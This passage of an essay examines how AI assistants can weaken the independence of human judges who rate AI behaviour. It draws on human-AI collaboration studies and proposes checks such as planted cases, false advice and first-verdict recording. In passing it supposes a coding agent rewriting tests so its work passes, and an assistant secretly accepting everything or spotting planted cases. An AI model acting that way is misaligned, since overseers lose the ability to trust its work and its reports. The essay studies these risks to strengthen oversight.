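0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

If three judges decide independently and each is right 80 per cent of the time, their majority verdict is right 89.6 per cent of the time. If all three copy one assistant that is also right 80 per cent of the time, they always agree, and their majority verdict is right only 80 per cent of the time.

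Partial copying is easy to miss. Suppose each judge copies the assistant in a random half of cases and judges the rest independently:

| How the judges decide | Each judge's accuracy | Majority's accuracy | Majority's accuracy where the assistant is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 80% | 89.6% | 89.6% |
| Copying in half of cases | 80% | 84.8% | 35.2% |
| Always copying | 80% | 80% | 0% |

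A team that scored each judge separately would see no change, but the panel would have lost most of its ability to correct the assistant. Real judges are never fully independent because they read the same log, and an assistant adds another shared source of error.

The independence of the final verdict depends on how the first one is used. If judges can revise their first verdict after seeing the AI's answer, the assistant can still persuade them to abandon a correct one. Recording the first verdict at least makes it possible to see when this happened.

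A team could instead combine the judge's verdict with the assistant's by a fixed rule, without letting the judge revise. Suppose a judge misses 30 per cent of unacceptable behaviour and the assistant misses 20 per cent, with independent errors. If a behaviour fails whenever either rejects it, only 6 per cent of unacceptable behaviour is accepted. Even an assistant that secretly accepted everything would raise this only to 30 per cent, the judge's own rate.

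The rule increases false rejections. If the judge wrongly rejects 10 per cent of acceptable behaviour and the assistant 5 per cent, the rule rejects 14.5 per cent. A fixed rule also prevents the judge from learning from the assistant, even when the assistant points to a decisive line in the log. Judges who know the rule may also exaggerate their verdicts to get the result they want.

Judges who never see the assistant's output avoid its influence altogether. They also provide the comparison a team needs to tell whether the other designs work. But they get no help with long logs, and the team has to pay them as well as the assisted judges.

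### When should people and AI work separately?

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025, revised August 2026) worked out which cases to automate, which to give to people with AI help and which to leave to people alone. In 2024 they had online participants decide whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They used GPT-4o, without web access, to estimate the probability that each statement was true, and adjusted the estimates so that statements rated 70 per cent likely were true about 70 per cent of the time.

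Call this probability *x*, and let *V*(*x*) be the share of people who answer correctly after seeing it. Someone who simply copied the AI would be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. To maximise accuracy, the AI should decide alone wherever

*V*(*x*) < max(*x*, 1 − *x*)

In the first stage, which had 1,501 participants, people would have done better by copying the AI on statements where *x* was below 0.33 or above 0.69. When *x* was 0.5, copying would have been no better than a coin toss, but people were right 62 per cent of the time.

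The second stage tested several arrangements on new participants:

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% |
| People who see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI where confident, people alone on the rest | 74.7% |
| AI where confident, people who see its probability on the rest | 74.9% |

Once the AI handled the cases it was confident about, showing people its probability on the rest added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. Keeping people and AI separate therefore made almost no difference.

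People under-responded to the AI's predictions. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky describe how people combined the two sources with a formula:

log-odds of final answer = *b* × log-odds from the AI + *c* × log-odds from own information

Someone who correctly combined two independent sources would have *b* = *c* = 1. The fact-checkers had a *b* of 0.8 and a *c* of 1.6, so their main mistake was too much confidence in their own information. In an earlier radiology experiment, *b* was 0.26 and *c* was 0.87, so the radiologists' main mistake was discounting the AI. If judges already give too much weight to their own view, asking them to commit to it first could make this worse.

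People also made less effort when the AI was confident. They spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI gave it a 100 per cent chance of being true than when it gave it a 50 per cent chance. This only slightly affected the quality of their own information, mostly for statements the AI rated as probably false. But people who make less effort because the AI is confident are less likely to catch its confident errors.

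That earlier experiment, which Agarwal and colleagues first published in 2023, is also evidence for keeping human and AI judgements separate. The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the 227 radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, because the predictions helped when the AI was highly confident and did harm when it was uncertain. Giving radiologists the patient's clinical history, which the AI had not seen, improved their diagnoses. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that either the radiologist or the AI should decide most cases alone.

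As AI improves, people add less to overall accuracy. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, would be right on 86.4 per cent of the Wikipedia statements with web access. Letting people judge the 13.9 per cent of statements on which they are expected to do better than the model would raise overall accuracy by only 0.4 points. This gain is predicted from how people behaved in 2024, not measured in a new experiment.

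For judging acceptability, these results support separate verdicts more than they support automation. The calculations count every error equally and maximise average accuracy, so they favour confidence routing, which leaves errors the assistant makes with confidence unchecked.

### A review process for acceptability

A safety team could let judges use an assistant for most cases and add four checks on its influence, but nobody has shown that this combination works for judging AI behaviour.

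First, the team would send a random sample of cases, including some on which the assistant and the assisted judge agreed, to judges who have never used the assistant. Judges who switch the assistant off are a poorer comparison because they can keep judging as it did, as Vicente and Matute found with their tissue samples. A break may help judges forget a particular recommendation, but a learned blind spot could last longer. In the radiology experiment, radiologists who saw the same patient again at least two weeks later were not drawn towards an AI prediction they had seen before.

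The unaided judges should be able to answer "cannot tell". *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a study in which people working alone withheld an answer 36 per cent of the time, but almost never did so when they had the option of consulting an AI. If assisted judges give verdicts on cases that unaided judges can't assess, the assistant may have helped them understand the case or only made them willing to guess.

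A random sample contains too few failures to measure false acceptances. If 5 per cent of behaviours are unacceptable, a sample of 50 will contain two or three. The second check is therefore to plant cases with known answers, covering each kind of bad behaviour the team can think of. But even if judges catch all 20 planted examples of rewritten tests, they could still be missing up to about 14 per cent of such cases, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that they miss fewer than 1 per cent would take about 300 planted cases with no misses.

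Third, the team would give deliberately wrong advice, including both false assurances and false alarms, on some of the planted cases and compare the results with unaided verdicts on the same cases. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, gave invented notes to AI models that were checking computer code for security flaws. Notes claiming that a missing safeguard was present reduced detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. Notes claiming that an existing safeguard was missing never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models tended to look for the safeguard and find it. People may behave differently, though they too can check an alarm more easily than an assurance.

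The team should tell judges that some advice will be false, and should keep these test verdicts out of the target model's training data. The warning may make judges more careful than usual, so the test could underestimate their normal rate of overreliance.

The fourth check is to record verdicts before and after the judge sees the assistant's output, and to review the changes. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) uses the term "switch fraction" for how often people change their initial answer to adopt the AI's advice. The team should count switches to "acceptable" separately because they can create false acceptances.

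Suppose a judge rejects the coding agent's work because it rewrote two tests, then accepts it after the assistant explains that the tests were out of date. A reviewer who hasn't read the explanation could check whether the log and the project's documents show that the tests were out of date. If they do, the assistant helped. If only the assistant's explanation supports the change, the first verdict should stand until someone finds better evidence. Reviewers also need to see some unchanged verdicts, to catch mistakes that the judge and the assistant share.

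All this is expensive. Suppose a team judges 1,000 cases a week at 20 minutes each with the assistant, or about 333 hours of work:

| Additional work | Hours per week |
|---|---|
| 50 random cases, each judged by three unaided people for an hour | 150 |
| 100 planted cases at 20 minutes each | 33 |
| Review of 80 changed verdicts at 15 minutes each | 20 |

The checks add 203 hours, or 61 per cent, not counting the time needed to write realistic planted cases. Recording a first verdict may add more. It did not slow the veterinary radiologists, but doctors who answered before using GPT-4 took 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for those who used it from the start. The difference was significant only after the researchers excluded doctors who had not followed the instructions. A team could save money by using unaided judges mainly for the kinds of behaviour that would do the most harm.

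### When the unaided judge cannot understand the case

Independence helps only if judges have some ability to recognise bad behaviour. If three independent judges are each right half the time, their majority is also right half the time. If a behaviour looks so harmless that each judge is right only 40 per cent of the time, adding judges makes the verdict worse. The majority of three is then right 35 per cent of the time, and the majority of 11 only 25 per cent.

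An unaided judge might read every line of a change to a large program and not see that it opens a security hole. The verdict "acceptable" would be independent of the assistant but still wrong. Cases like this led Christiano to propose giving the judge AI help. When an assisted judge disagrees with an unaided one in such a case, the team can't tell from the disagreement which of them to believe.

Planted cases can partly avoid this problem, because the team knows what it planted even when the judges can't see it. If unaided judges miss a hidden security hole and assisted judges find it, the team has evidence that the assistant improves judges' understanding as well as influencing them. That evidence covers only the kinds of bad behaviour that the team knows how to create, and it is weak if the assistant can recognise a planted case.
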